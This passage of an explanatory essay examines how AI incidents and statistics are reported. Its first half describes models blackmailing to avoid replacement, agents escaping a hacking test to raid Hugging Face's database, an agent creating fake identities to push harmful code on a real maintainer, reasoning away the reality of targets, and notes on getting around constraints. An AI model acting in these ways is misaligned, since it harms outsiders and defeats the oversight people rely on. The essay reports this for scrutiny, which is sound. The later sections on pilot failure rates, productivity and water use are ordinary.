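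*Agentic Misalignment*, a follow-up by Lynch, Wright and colleagues that Anthropic published in June 2025, weakens the case for dismissing the result. Commentators had objected that Anthropic's scenario made blackmail the obvious next step. The follow-up tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goals and the company's, the blackmail all but disappeared. This suggests that the models were responding to the threat or the conflict, and not simply acting out whatever the compromising emails suggested.

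The researchers also asked Opus 4 to consider, before it acted, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being evaluated. A model's statements about its situation do not reliably show what drives its behaviour, but one would expect the opposite pattern if the model had blackmailed because it recognised a test.

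None of this shows how likely an office assistant built on Opus 4 is to threaten an employee. Lynch and colleagues knew of no such case in real use at the time, and they acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. An employer would need to know how often real work presents that choice, which the test was not designed to measure.

### When the test reached Hugging Face

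On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The company didn't know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent ran on OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

OpenAI had been running an internal test of how well the models could hack, with their refusals reduced and without the classifiers that protect its public products. The models had no direct access to the internet, but they found weaknesses in the test environment and got online. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and took them from its production database. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test. A week later it added that they had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services during the incident.

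Many outlets chose the same word for this:

- Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, for the German broadcaster DW
- BBC News' *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched ‘unprecedented’ cyber-attack* (2026)
- Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*
- NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*

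All four headlines attribute the "rogue" idea to OpenAI, using "says", "admits" or "blamed", but OpenAI's announcement doesn't contain the word. The newsrooms credited the company with their own interpretation, which could lead readers to treat it as a confession. OpenAI's own headline misled in the other direction. It said OpenAI and Hugging Face were partnering "to address security incident during model evaluation", which makes a break-in by one company's software into another's sound like a joint project.

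None of the four headlines mentions that OpenAI had set out to test hacking and had reduced the safeguards. The BBC and Scientific American mention a security test in their opening paragraphs, but a reader might think OpenAI was testing its own defences. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) was clearer on the first day, pointing out that models are most capable of complex attacks when developers remove the safeguards against them.

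"Escaped" was misleading in a different way. Scientific American wrote that the agent "freed itself from confinement", which might suggest that a copy of it had got away. One headline that the security writer Graham Cluley collected went further, saying "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation". Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) also describes the system as having "gone rogue", but explains that the models kept running on OpenAI's computers throughout. The agents had reached the internet, and OpenAI could still switch them off.

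### "Only software"

The corrections came quickly, and some were selective too. Cluley (2026), in *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face*, blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its test. He quoted the researcher Eryk Salvaggio, who complained that the phrase "AI models went rogue" omits that OpenAI removed its security blocks and ran tests "on a machine with a live network connection". Salvaggio, who expanded the argument in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, was right that the headlines had left out the company's choices.

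But his summary also omits one of the most important facts in the case. OpenAI had limited the connection to installing software packages, and the models broke through that limit. The barrier was weak, and Cluley reasonably says that such a test should have no connection at all. But a reader told only of "a live network connection" would picture a computer that was simply online.

Mogull (2026) wrote in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that the AI had acted to achieve its defined objective and had not turned on anyone. This agrees with OpenAI's account of the motive, but the title misdescribes the request. OpenAI had asked the models to solve a set of hacking problems, not to take the answers from another company. That company still has a valid complaint, even though the models were pursuing the task they were given.

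In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander concedes to sceptics that OpenAI may have botched its test environment, that models have cheated on tests for years, and that Hugging Face itself used an AI to investigate the attack. He still thinks people who play the incident down are missing the point. He argues that the model was doing what it was told only in the sense that nobody had thought to tell it not to rob another company. He considers this misalignment, a gap between what developers intend and what a model does.

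Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, disagrees. In an interview the institute published, she says that basic engineering could have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomy or intent suits OpenAI because it excuses the company while making its products look powerful. Her first claim gained support in August, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported from OpenAI's technical review that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by agents on 27 June, and that the staff on call had decided the test did not need to stop.

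That warning changes the July story more than any choice of verb does. People who had read only the first reports would think the agents surprised everybody, while those who had read only Khlaaf might conclude that the models' behaviour was irrelevant. But a sealed environment would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face without changing what they were inclined to try, and a buyer of such a model has reason to care about both the containment and the inclinations.

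The technology newsletter Platformer cited further Reuters reporting in a piece about "AI denialism". Three unnamed people had told Reuters about an agent that left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on getting around OpenAI's internal constraints. Reuters could not establish whether this was connected to Hugging Face, and Platformer included that caveat. Without it, the notes would have looked like an earlier part of the same story.

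Much of the argument concerned language. Newport, who also criticized the Amazon stories for what they implied, collected phrases such as the Wall Street Journal's "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares" and a joke by the Associated Press about the director of *The Terminator*. The media lawyer Anika Collier Navaroli, in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, compared the agents to a young relative who had worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password on holiday. Whether or not "rogue" is a suitable word, her comparison omits a difference between the two cases. The agents broke into the database of a company that had no part in the test, whereas the child used a service that the hotel provides to its guests.

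### The UK institute's July test

A week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI found that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, explains that the agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers. The testers had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because they had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well.

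In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real, publicly used software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, although some of the agents' actions had limited effects outside the test.

AISI made 122 runs with seven models, and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds the number of runs in which Mythos 5 was responsible. Together the two documents give this breakdown:

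| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 | 19 |

"Ten of 122" is accurate, but that 8 per cent is an average across all six models. The rate was 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and zero for the other five. AISI wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of runs had gone as intended, which is true of the total but generous as a description of Mythos 5.

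The 43 runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI also says most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. 21 per cent is therefore an unreliable estimate of what another 43 runs would produce.

The headline of Moon (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, names OpenAI first, though OpenAI's model accounted for only two actions, both in one run. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, opened with an agent that had "planted malicious code in a real software project", which suggests that the code got in. The site also sought out and quoted AISI's plea for "caution and nuance". Lagonsin (2026), *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, used "rogue" in the headline and mentioned the internet access,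 the missing filters and the number of runs near the top.

Liu and Gold did the same in their CNN report, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*. They called the case the latest example of a model "going rogue", but they also gave the number of runs, the lowered guardrails and the absence of any known harm. They explained that AISI had allowed internet access, whereas the models in the earlier incidents had got out by themselves. The report was informative despite the loaded phrase, but it mistakenly referred to 122 "challenges" when AISI had set essentially one challenge 122 times. Results from one challenge are much weaker evidence about how the models behave in general than results from 122 different ones.

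Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Most headlines had no room for this caveat.

AISI's test conditions contributed to the behaviour but don't fully account for it. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, much like the blackmail scenario, in which other options were closed off. But AISI reports that agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. The open connection and the missing classifiers explain why nothing stopped the agents, but not why Mythos 5 tried to deceive a stranger when five other models in the same test did not.

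AISI's own description, "a controlled evaluation, not in ordinary use", could also reassure readers too much. It is true and important that the activity did not happen in ordinary use, but "controlled" may suggest closer oversight than there was. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the 28th through general security monitoring, because the test had no live monitoring. AISI says this further down, and admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on vigilant people.

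Anthropic's disclosures about its own tests suggest how much the conditions matter. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. It later found a fourth in records the search had missed. In these cases the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a mistake had connected it to the internet. Four incidents among more than 141,000 records can't be compared directly with AISI's nine runs out of 43, because the models and tasks differed and Anthropic counted successful break-ins while AISI counted attempts. A reporter could still present either figure as the rate at which Claude misbehaves in tests.

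### A replay reported as the attack

In October AISI published a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. On 28 October Tech Times UK published *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026), whose headline continued "Even When Tests Flagged the Risk to Real People". The subheading described the harmful code and the fake identities from July. Most readers would gather that somebody had warned the agent during its attack on the software project and that it had continued anyway.

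Nobody had warned Mythos 5, before it submitted the harmful code, that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave the warnings afterwards, in replays that involved no real people. On a long task, an agent periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the submission, inserted the warnings, and let the model carry on while another program without internet access made up the results of everything it did.

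After about four such insertions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when the researchers asked it separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 insertions, it still attacked in every replay they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. The headline would have been fairer to the July case, and no less worrying, if it had said that the model attacked despite repeated evidence in a reconstruction. It would also have needed to mention that an explicit prohibition prevented the attack in the other 22 replays.

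In July the model had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often reached this conclusion by bad reasoning. For example, the software project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and Mythos 5 took this to mean that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so it was almost no evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the target was not real, which would have allowed the model to continue.

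They call this "motivated reasoning" but are careful not to claim too much, since their evidence is the model's own text. If they are right, it weakens a common argument for dismissing test results, which is that a model that noted it was in a simulation knew nobody would get hurt. Mythos 5 also described its situation as a simulation when a real person was involved. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model mentions being in a simulation.

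To find out whether the July case was isolated, the researchers ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, and four other models did so in 0.3 to 8 per cent. Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 never did.

Järviniemi and colleagues decline to say that Anthropic fixed the problem in its newer models, because those models were also far more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have improved, or they may be better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 per cent may instead overstate what it would do on a real network.

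AISI had reported on that model a month earlier under a title that a newspaper could have printed unchanged, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Readers can tell from "in simulations" that no outsider was involved, but not how much to worry. A different test gives a very different impression. In Gray Swan's tracker, the later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of any model. One reporter could write that OpenAI's flagship line is the most trustworthy on the market, another that it attacks strangers in a third of trials, and both could cite a primary document. The two tests used different model versions, tasks, filters and definitions of misconduct.

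## Figures reported without the conditions they depend on

Three of the best-known figures about AI concern failed company projects, slower programmers and the water that chatbots use. They reached many readers without basic details such as whom the researchers asked, what they counted as success, or when they took the measurement. Readers of the Amazon stories could at least divide the job cuts by a published headcount, but anyone checking these three figures needed long technical documents, one of which was hard to obtain.

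### The 95 per cent failure rate

On 18 August 2025 the business magazine Fortune ran the headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing" (Estrada, 2025). Generative AI produces text, images or code, and a pilot is a small trial a company runs before committing to a tool. According to Wiblin (2026), a podcast episode about the statistic, dozens of other outlets repeated the figure, and it contributed to a fall in US technology shares.

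The report behind the story is *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025). It came from NANDA, a project with roots in the MIT Media Lab that develops technical standards for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 the researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Their main chart shows the share of organisations that reached each stage with two kinds of AI.

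| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95 per cent counts every organisation that didn't succeed with a custom tool, including those that never tried one. Out of 100 organisations, 40 never looked into a custom tool, 40 looked but ran no pilot, 15 ran a pilot that didn't succeed, and 5 succeeded. Wiblin compares the headline to saying that 95 per cent of Tinder users have failing marriages when 80 per cent of them have never been on a date. He puts the success rate among the 20 organisations that ran a pilot at a quarter.

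The analyst Scott Raynovich complains in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) that the chart doesn't show what the 5 per cent is a share of. If it were a share of pilots, Fortune's headline would be right. But Challapally and colleagues also write that about 83 per cent of chatbot pilots led to implementation, which is close to the 80 per cent given by dividing 40 by 50. The same division for custom tools gives 25 per cent, so Wiblin's reading fits the report better. The researchers nevertheless wrote of a "95% failure rate for enterprise AI solutions", and Estrada quoted that phrase accurately, so the mistake was already in the source, as it is with many exaggerated press releases.

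The meaning of "success" also shifts within the report. In the summary, it means that a tool reached production. Beside the chart, it means that users or executives had noted a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, it means deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets, with returns measured six months after the pilot. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school whom Raynovich quotes, pointed out that a tool could be unsuccessful under the definition beside the chart and still have produced some returns. A tool that saved everyone ten minutes a day would count as a failure if nobody thought it remarkable. Yet the summary claims that 95 per cent of organisations were getting "zero return".

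The sample is too small to support a precise rate. If the chart describes the 52 organisations that gave interviews, as Wiblin infers, then 5 per cent is two or three of them. Three successes in 52 are compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 16 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval). Roughly ten of the organisations would have run pilots, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of 7 to 65 per cent. These ranges assume a random sample, but the researchers acknowledge that organisations willing to talk about AI may differ from the rest.

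Estrada gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, between two and three times the real numbers. She had interviewed Challapally, the lead author, so the larger numbers may have come from him or from another draft. Tech.co's *MIT Finds 95% of Enterprise AI Pilots Fail to Boost Revenues* printed the same inflated sample. Estrada also wrote that tools companies built themselves succeeded "one-third as often" as those they bought, but the report's figure is half as often. Few readers could have caught the differences. Sanders wrote in *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines* that the report could not be found when the story appeared, and that the research team didn't answer requests made through its online form.

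Even the comparison between buying and building tools is hard to interpret. According to the report, tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67 per cent of the time and in-house tools about 33 per cent. If those were success rates, the overall rate would have to lie between them, and neither 5 nor 25 per cent does. In one table, the report labels nearly the same two numbers as shares of all deployments rather than success rates.

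The researchers had an interest in the conclusion. They blame AI tools that don't learn or remember, recommend agents that do, and name NANDA as one of the frameworks for building them. Wiblin notes that all four authors were working on such technology. Fortune (2025) raised the possible incentive three days after its first story, but saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the results. The missing definitions and small numbers weaken the claim whatever the researchers' motives were.

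Some of the critics overreached too. Wiblin says that a quarter of custom projects rapidly "turn a profit", but an executive's remark about productivity could be enough for a project to meet the chart's definition. According to the summary of his episode, over 90 per cent of staff at the surveyed companies regularly use chatbots. In the report's text, 90 per cent is the share of companies where workers reported such use, although a chart in the report labels it as a share of employees. Raynovich argues that his firm's database of more than 130 successful projects makes a 95 per cent failure rate impossible. But he admits that the database favours successes, and 130 would be easy to find among many thousands of companies even if nearly all the others had failed.

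Articles in 2026 were still repeating the 95 percent claim after the systems it described had been superseded. The research ended in June 2025, so a pilot that researchers assessed six months after it finished must have used AI from 2024 or earlier. *An MIT study found 95 percent of corporate generative AI pilots delivered …* (James, 2026) repeated the claim in July, and *Enterprise GenAI Pilots Fail to Move P&L 95% of the Time* (Blake, 2026) repeated it in November. Blake's text dates the report to 2025, but the headline is in the present tense. Between those two articles, Zava (2026) tried to reconstruct the number from the report in *The MIT '95% of AI Pilots Fail' Statistic Doesn't Hold Up* and could not.

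The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that in a small, self-selected group of organisations in early 2025, most had not deployed a custom AI tool with an effect that anyone described as marked, while chatbots had spread much further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found a similar gap in a later survey. Nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use of AI somewhere in their organisation, but most organisations were still trying to turn individual productivity into financial results. McKinsey sells advice on that problem. Its finding also concerns profits, which may not appear until some time after the tools have started to help.

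### Nineteen per cent slower

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a much better study, but its result still spread more widely than the conditions it depended on. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

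Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the study they still believed it had done so by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40 per cent.

The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent longer, so the trial is decent evidence that AI slowed these programmers down, but weak evidence that the slowdown was 19 per cent specifically. The unadjusted difference was 34 per cent. Becker and colleagues reduced it because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, according to the programmers' own forecasts.

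The setting was unusual in ways that probably favoured working without AI. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. AI slowed people down more on the tasks they knew best. Only 44 per cent had used Cursor before, though those who had were slowed by a similar amount. The paper says its results don't imply that AI tools are useless in other settings, or that later models wouldn't speed up the same people on the same projects. It adds that AI might well have helped newcomers to a project or people starting a small one.

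METR (2025) later explained how it had tried to keep these conditions with the result. Its staff considered leading with the finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them, which they thought was more robust than the slowdown they had measured. They decided against it because playing down the slowdown would have let their own views of AI shape the report. They expected the main chart to circulate without the paper, so they put the programmers' experience, the size of the projects and the numbers of people and tasks in the chart's title and subtitle.

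This seems to have worked on some reporters. Reuters' headline, *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds*, kept two of the conditions, and the article's first sentence added that the programmers knew the code. The AI critic Gary Marcus used a broader title, *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, which is hedged but leaves out the programmers' experience, the projects and the date. Other people thought METR was being too cautious. In the discussion of a thread by Ruby, one of the programmers in the trial, a commenter accused the researchers of spinning the study as narrowly as possible and argued that AI would slow down nearly everyone except incompetent programmers doing routine work. The trial can't establish that, because it covered only sixteen experts working on code they already knew.

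METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February alongside those of the first trial.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

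People soon began posting that METR had found an 18 per cent productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, correctly objected that METR had not claimed this. The figure is based on ten people, the confidence intervals for both later estimates include no change, and METR calls the data unreliable.

Its main reason is that programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One wrote of avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

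Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64 per cent, but if the programmer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. Because tasks can be left out in this way, METR thinks its late-2025 estimates are probably lower bounds for these programmers. A re-analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall and 12 per cent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, but it could include only tasks that people had submitted.

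A survey avoids this problem, but its results depend on what it asks. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI was helping them. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. These answers can both be true, since a researcher might use AI to build in an hour a chart that would have taken a day, but that they wouldn't have bothered to make without AI. A reporter who called the threefold figure a productivity gain would be using the definition that METR considers more likely to exaggerate the gain.

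METR also doubts the answers. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains of any group. The research group Epoch AI has instead had language models estimate how long engineers' AI-assisted work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI calls the result an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

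In February 2026, METR judged that AI probably sped programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but it couldn't measure by how much. The 19 per cent figure remains a sound description of 16 people using the tools of early 2025, but people still cite it as if it were evidence about the tools of late 2026. An article by Dubach, updated in October 2026, opens with the trial under a title claiming that productivity hasn't moved. Its summary is more accurate than the title, acknowledging that METR's later estimates could not establish the current gains.

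### Five drops or a whole bottle

Estimates of chatbot water use differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. A story in Undark (2025), republished from WIRED, cites the popular claim that writing an email with AI consumes a bottle of water. As stated, the claim omits the size of the bottle, the AI model, the length of the email and the location of the data centre. The experts interviewed for the story said that nobody can calculate a query's water use by applying one number to an "average" request.

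Data centres use most of their on-site water for cooling. Water carries heat from the processors to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. Electric cooling saves water on site but takes more power, and power plants often use water too. Data centres also need more cooling in summer. The same email could therefore use very different amounts of water depending on the data centre and the season, and researchers who count the power plants' water will get a higher figure than those who don't.

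Company figures are far lower. In 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about one-fifteenth of a teaspoon of water, or 0.3 millilitres. He didn't define an average query or say whether the figure included training the model. Google gave more detail that August. Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* reports that the company put the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in May 2025 at 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. That is about five drops, and a half-litre bottle holds more than 1,900 times as much.

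Google's energy figure is fairly complete for what it covers. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) explained that it includes idle chips and equipment such as cooling. The water figure is less direct, because Google multiplied the energy per prompt by the average water use of all its data centres in 2024, according to TechRepublic's *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water*. Dividing the published water figure by the energy figure gives about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. The rate could be higher for a prompt sent to a data centre in a hot, dry place and lower in a cool one.

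TechRepublic calls this an "average" query, but Google reported the median, so half of all text prompts used less and half used more. If a small share of prompts is very long, the average could be much higher. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts therefore doesn't give Gemini's total water use. Mytton adds that Google never precisely defines a prompt, and the figure leaves out the model's training.

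Shaolei Ren, a University of California professor whose research Google had cited, made the sharpest objection. PC Gamer reported that he told The Verge Google was "hiding the critical information" because it had left out the water that power plants use to generate the electricity. Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt* reported that he also complained that Google had compared its figure, which covers only water used on site, with the highest total in his study, which also includes water used by power plants. According to ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI*, Ren said that including power plants would bring the figure to 50 millilitres per prompt. Google disputes his criticism.

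Ren is right that Google's figure of five drops omits the water used by power plants, but including it would not bring the total near 50 millilitres. Gas and nuclear plants typically consume at most a few litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At 3 litres, a prompt that uses 0.24 watt-hours would add 0.7 millilitres, for a total of about 1 millilitre. That is nearly four times Google's figure and a fiftieth of the one that ITdaily attributes to Ren. To reach 50 millilitres, the plants would have to use more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour.

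The difference in dates probably explains much of the gap. Google says its energy use per text prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. At that rate, a prompt would have used about 32 millilitres of water, including the water used at power plants, which is much closer to Ren's number. The similarity may be partly luck, since Google had not published its data when Ren made his estimate. But a reasonable estimate of AI's water use could be badly out of date a year later.

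In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, the blogger Andy Masley, who checks popular claims about AI and the environment, objected to The Verge's coverage of Ren's criticism. Many people believe that chatbots add noticeably to their water use, and he thought The Verge's headline would strengthen this belief. He has a point, because even the fuller total is about a fifth of a teaspoon. The Verge could accurately report that Google had left something out and still leave readers more mistaken about their own water use.

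### The thousandfold error

The best-known mistake about AI and water came from a wrong unit in a government document. In *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao described a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile. She wrote that it could use more than a thousand times as much water as the roughly 88,000 people living there.

In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley questioned the figure. Hao and her Chilean collaborator investigated, and Hao (2025) published a correction showing her calculations. Google had told the Chilean government that the data centre could use 169 litres of drinking water a second, which is about 5.33 billion litres a year. The document on residential water use labelled its figures as litres, but they were in cubic metres (1,000 litres each). The residents had used 5.10 billion litres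 in 2019, so the data centre could have used 1.045 times as much.

Dividing total water use by the number of residents would have exposed the error. If the document's figures were in litres, each resident would use about 58 litres a year, which is less than a glass of water a day for all uses. With the correct unit, the figure is about 159 litres a day. Hao accepts that she should have made a check like this, and her reply to Masley shows that she had tried others. Chilean journalists and organisations who had followed the story had corroborated the numbers, but people who rely on the same document will repeat the same mistake.

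The correction didn't end the dispute. Masley puts the data centre's use at 0.22 times the residents' and says that Hao was wrong by a factor of 4,500. The unit error accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the rest comes from his assumption that the data centre would draw about a fifth of what its permit allowed. Hao kept the maximum because she found no scientific consensus on how much to subtract, and companies sometimes ask for more later. Amazon, for example, sought 48 per cent more water for three data centres in Spain. Hao's new sentence says that the data centre "could use" more water than the residents, which is accurate for a permitted maximum. Masley writes that it is "actually using" 0.22 times as much, but it was using no water because Google halted the project in 2024, after a court told the company to reconsider the effects of climate change.

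Masley also gives the data centre's share of the municipal water system, which supplies more than just the homes in Cerrillos. Applying his two percentages to Hao's maximum gives four defensible answers to the same question.

| Compared with | If it used the permitted maximum | If it used what Masley expects |
|---|---|---|
| Water used by residents of Cerrillos | 104.5% | 22% |
| Water in the municipal system | about 14% | 3% |

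A reporter could truthfully say that the data centre needs more water than a town of 88,000 people, or that it needs 3 per cent of the local supply. Someone planning for drought would want to know the maximum amount of water the data centre is permitted to use, as a share of the water system. Neither Hao nor Masley led with that figure.

Hao's second correction was to a definition. The book had stated that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The number was right, but the researchers who produced it were estimating withdrawal, the amount that data centres and power plants take in. A power plant that draws water from a river and returns most of it warmer withdraws a lot but consumes little.

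### From one prompt to a town's water

One person's chatbot use can take a trivial amount of water even if a data centre's total water use is serious. For scale, the water used for 100 prompts a day can be compared with the 159 litres that a resident of Cerrillos uses at home.

| Water per prompt | Water for 100 prompts | Share of 159 litres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 ml (Google, on site only) | 26 ml | 0.02% |
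| 1 ml (with power plants) | 0.1 litres | 0.06% |
| 50 ml (attributed to Ren) | 5 litres | 3% |
| 500 ml (a bottle for each email) | 50 litres | 31% |

On either of the lower estimates, giving up chatbots would save less water than taking a slightly shorter shower. If every prompt used a bottle of water, though, a heavy user would have a good reason to cut down. Prompts also use little electricity. Google equates a median prompt with less than nine seconds of television, so 100 prompts equal about 15 minutes.

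At 169 litres a second, the data centre in Cerrillos would draw 14.6 million litres of water a day, as much as 92,000 residents use at home. At Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt, that is enough for 56 billion prompts, or 100 each for 560 million people. Those prompts would add only a fiftieth of 1 per cent to each person's daily water use, but together they would take more water than all the residents of Cerrillos use at home, from a single local source, in a country that was nearing its 15th straight year of drought. A data centre also does much besides answering prompts, so a per-prompt figure is a poor guide to how much water a particular town will have to supply.

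Comparisons with other industries need the same care. Undark reports that a burger takes more than 400 gallons of water to produce, or about 1,500 litres. At Google's figure, that is enough for nearly six million prompts. But the burger's total includes the water used to produce its ingredients, while Google's figure excludes the water used to generate its electricity. With power plants included, the same amount of water covers about 1.5 million prompts. The conclusion for an individual doesn't change, but the first comparison understates the chatbot's relative water use by a factor of four.

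For a town, it can be better to leave out the water used by power plants, because the plants may draw on a river hundreds of miles away. Jonathan Koomey, a computing researcher who has studied data centres' water use, gives a different reason for excluding it: people seldom count such water for other industries. But he told Undark that nobody can "just hand-wave" the water away, and that each proposal needs its own assessment.

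An industry group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, dismissed the concern by saying that data centres use less water than America's golf courses. The country has about 16,000 courses, each of which could use 100,000 to 2 million gallons a day. The Google data centre that used the most water in 2024, in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day, more than the top of that range, though most of the company's others used far less. The national comparison may well be true, but it doesn't help a town decide on one data centre. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told Undark that data centres' water use was not a nationwide crisis in the near term, but would be a big problem in places already short of water.

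The public argument has continued in similar terms. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, released a podcast episode called *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), while communities across the United States were seeking moratoria on new data centres. Masley's numbers are a good answer to someone who feels guilty about using ChatGPT, but a resident asking whether the local aquifer can support a particular data centre needs to know the site's maximum permitted water use, its use in the hottest month and the state of the water supply.

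### What to print with a number

A figure about AI needs these details beside it, or at least in the same story:

- **Who or what the researchers measured,** how many, and how they chose them. "Sixteen experienced programmers" takes up little room.
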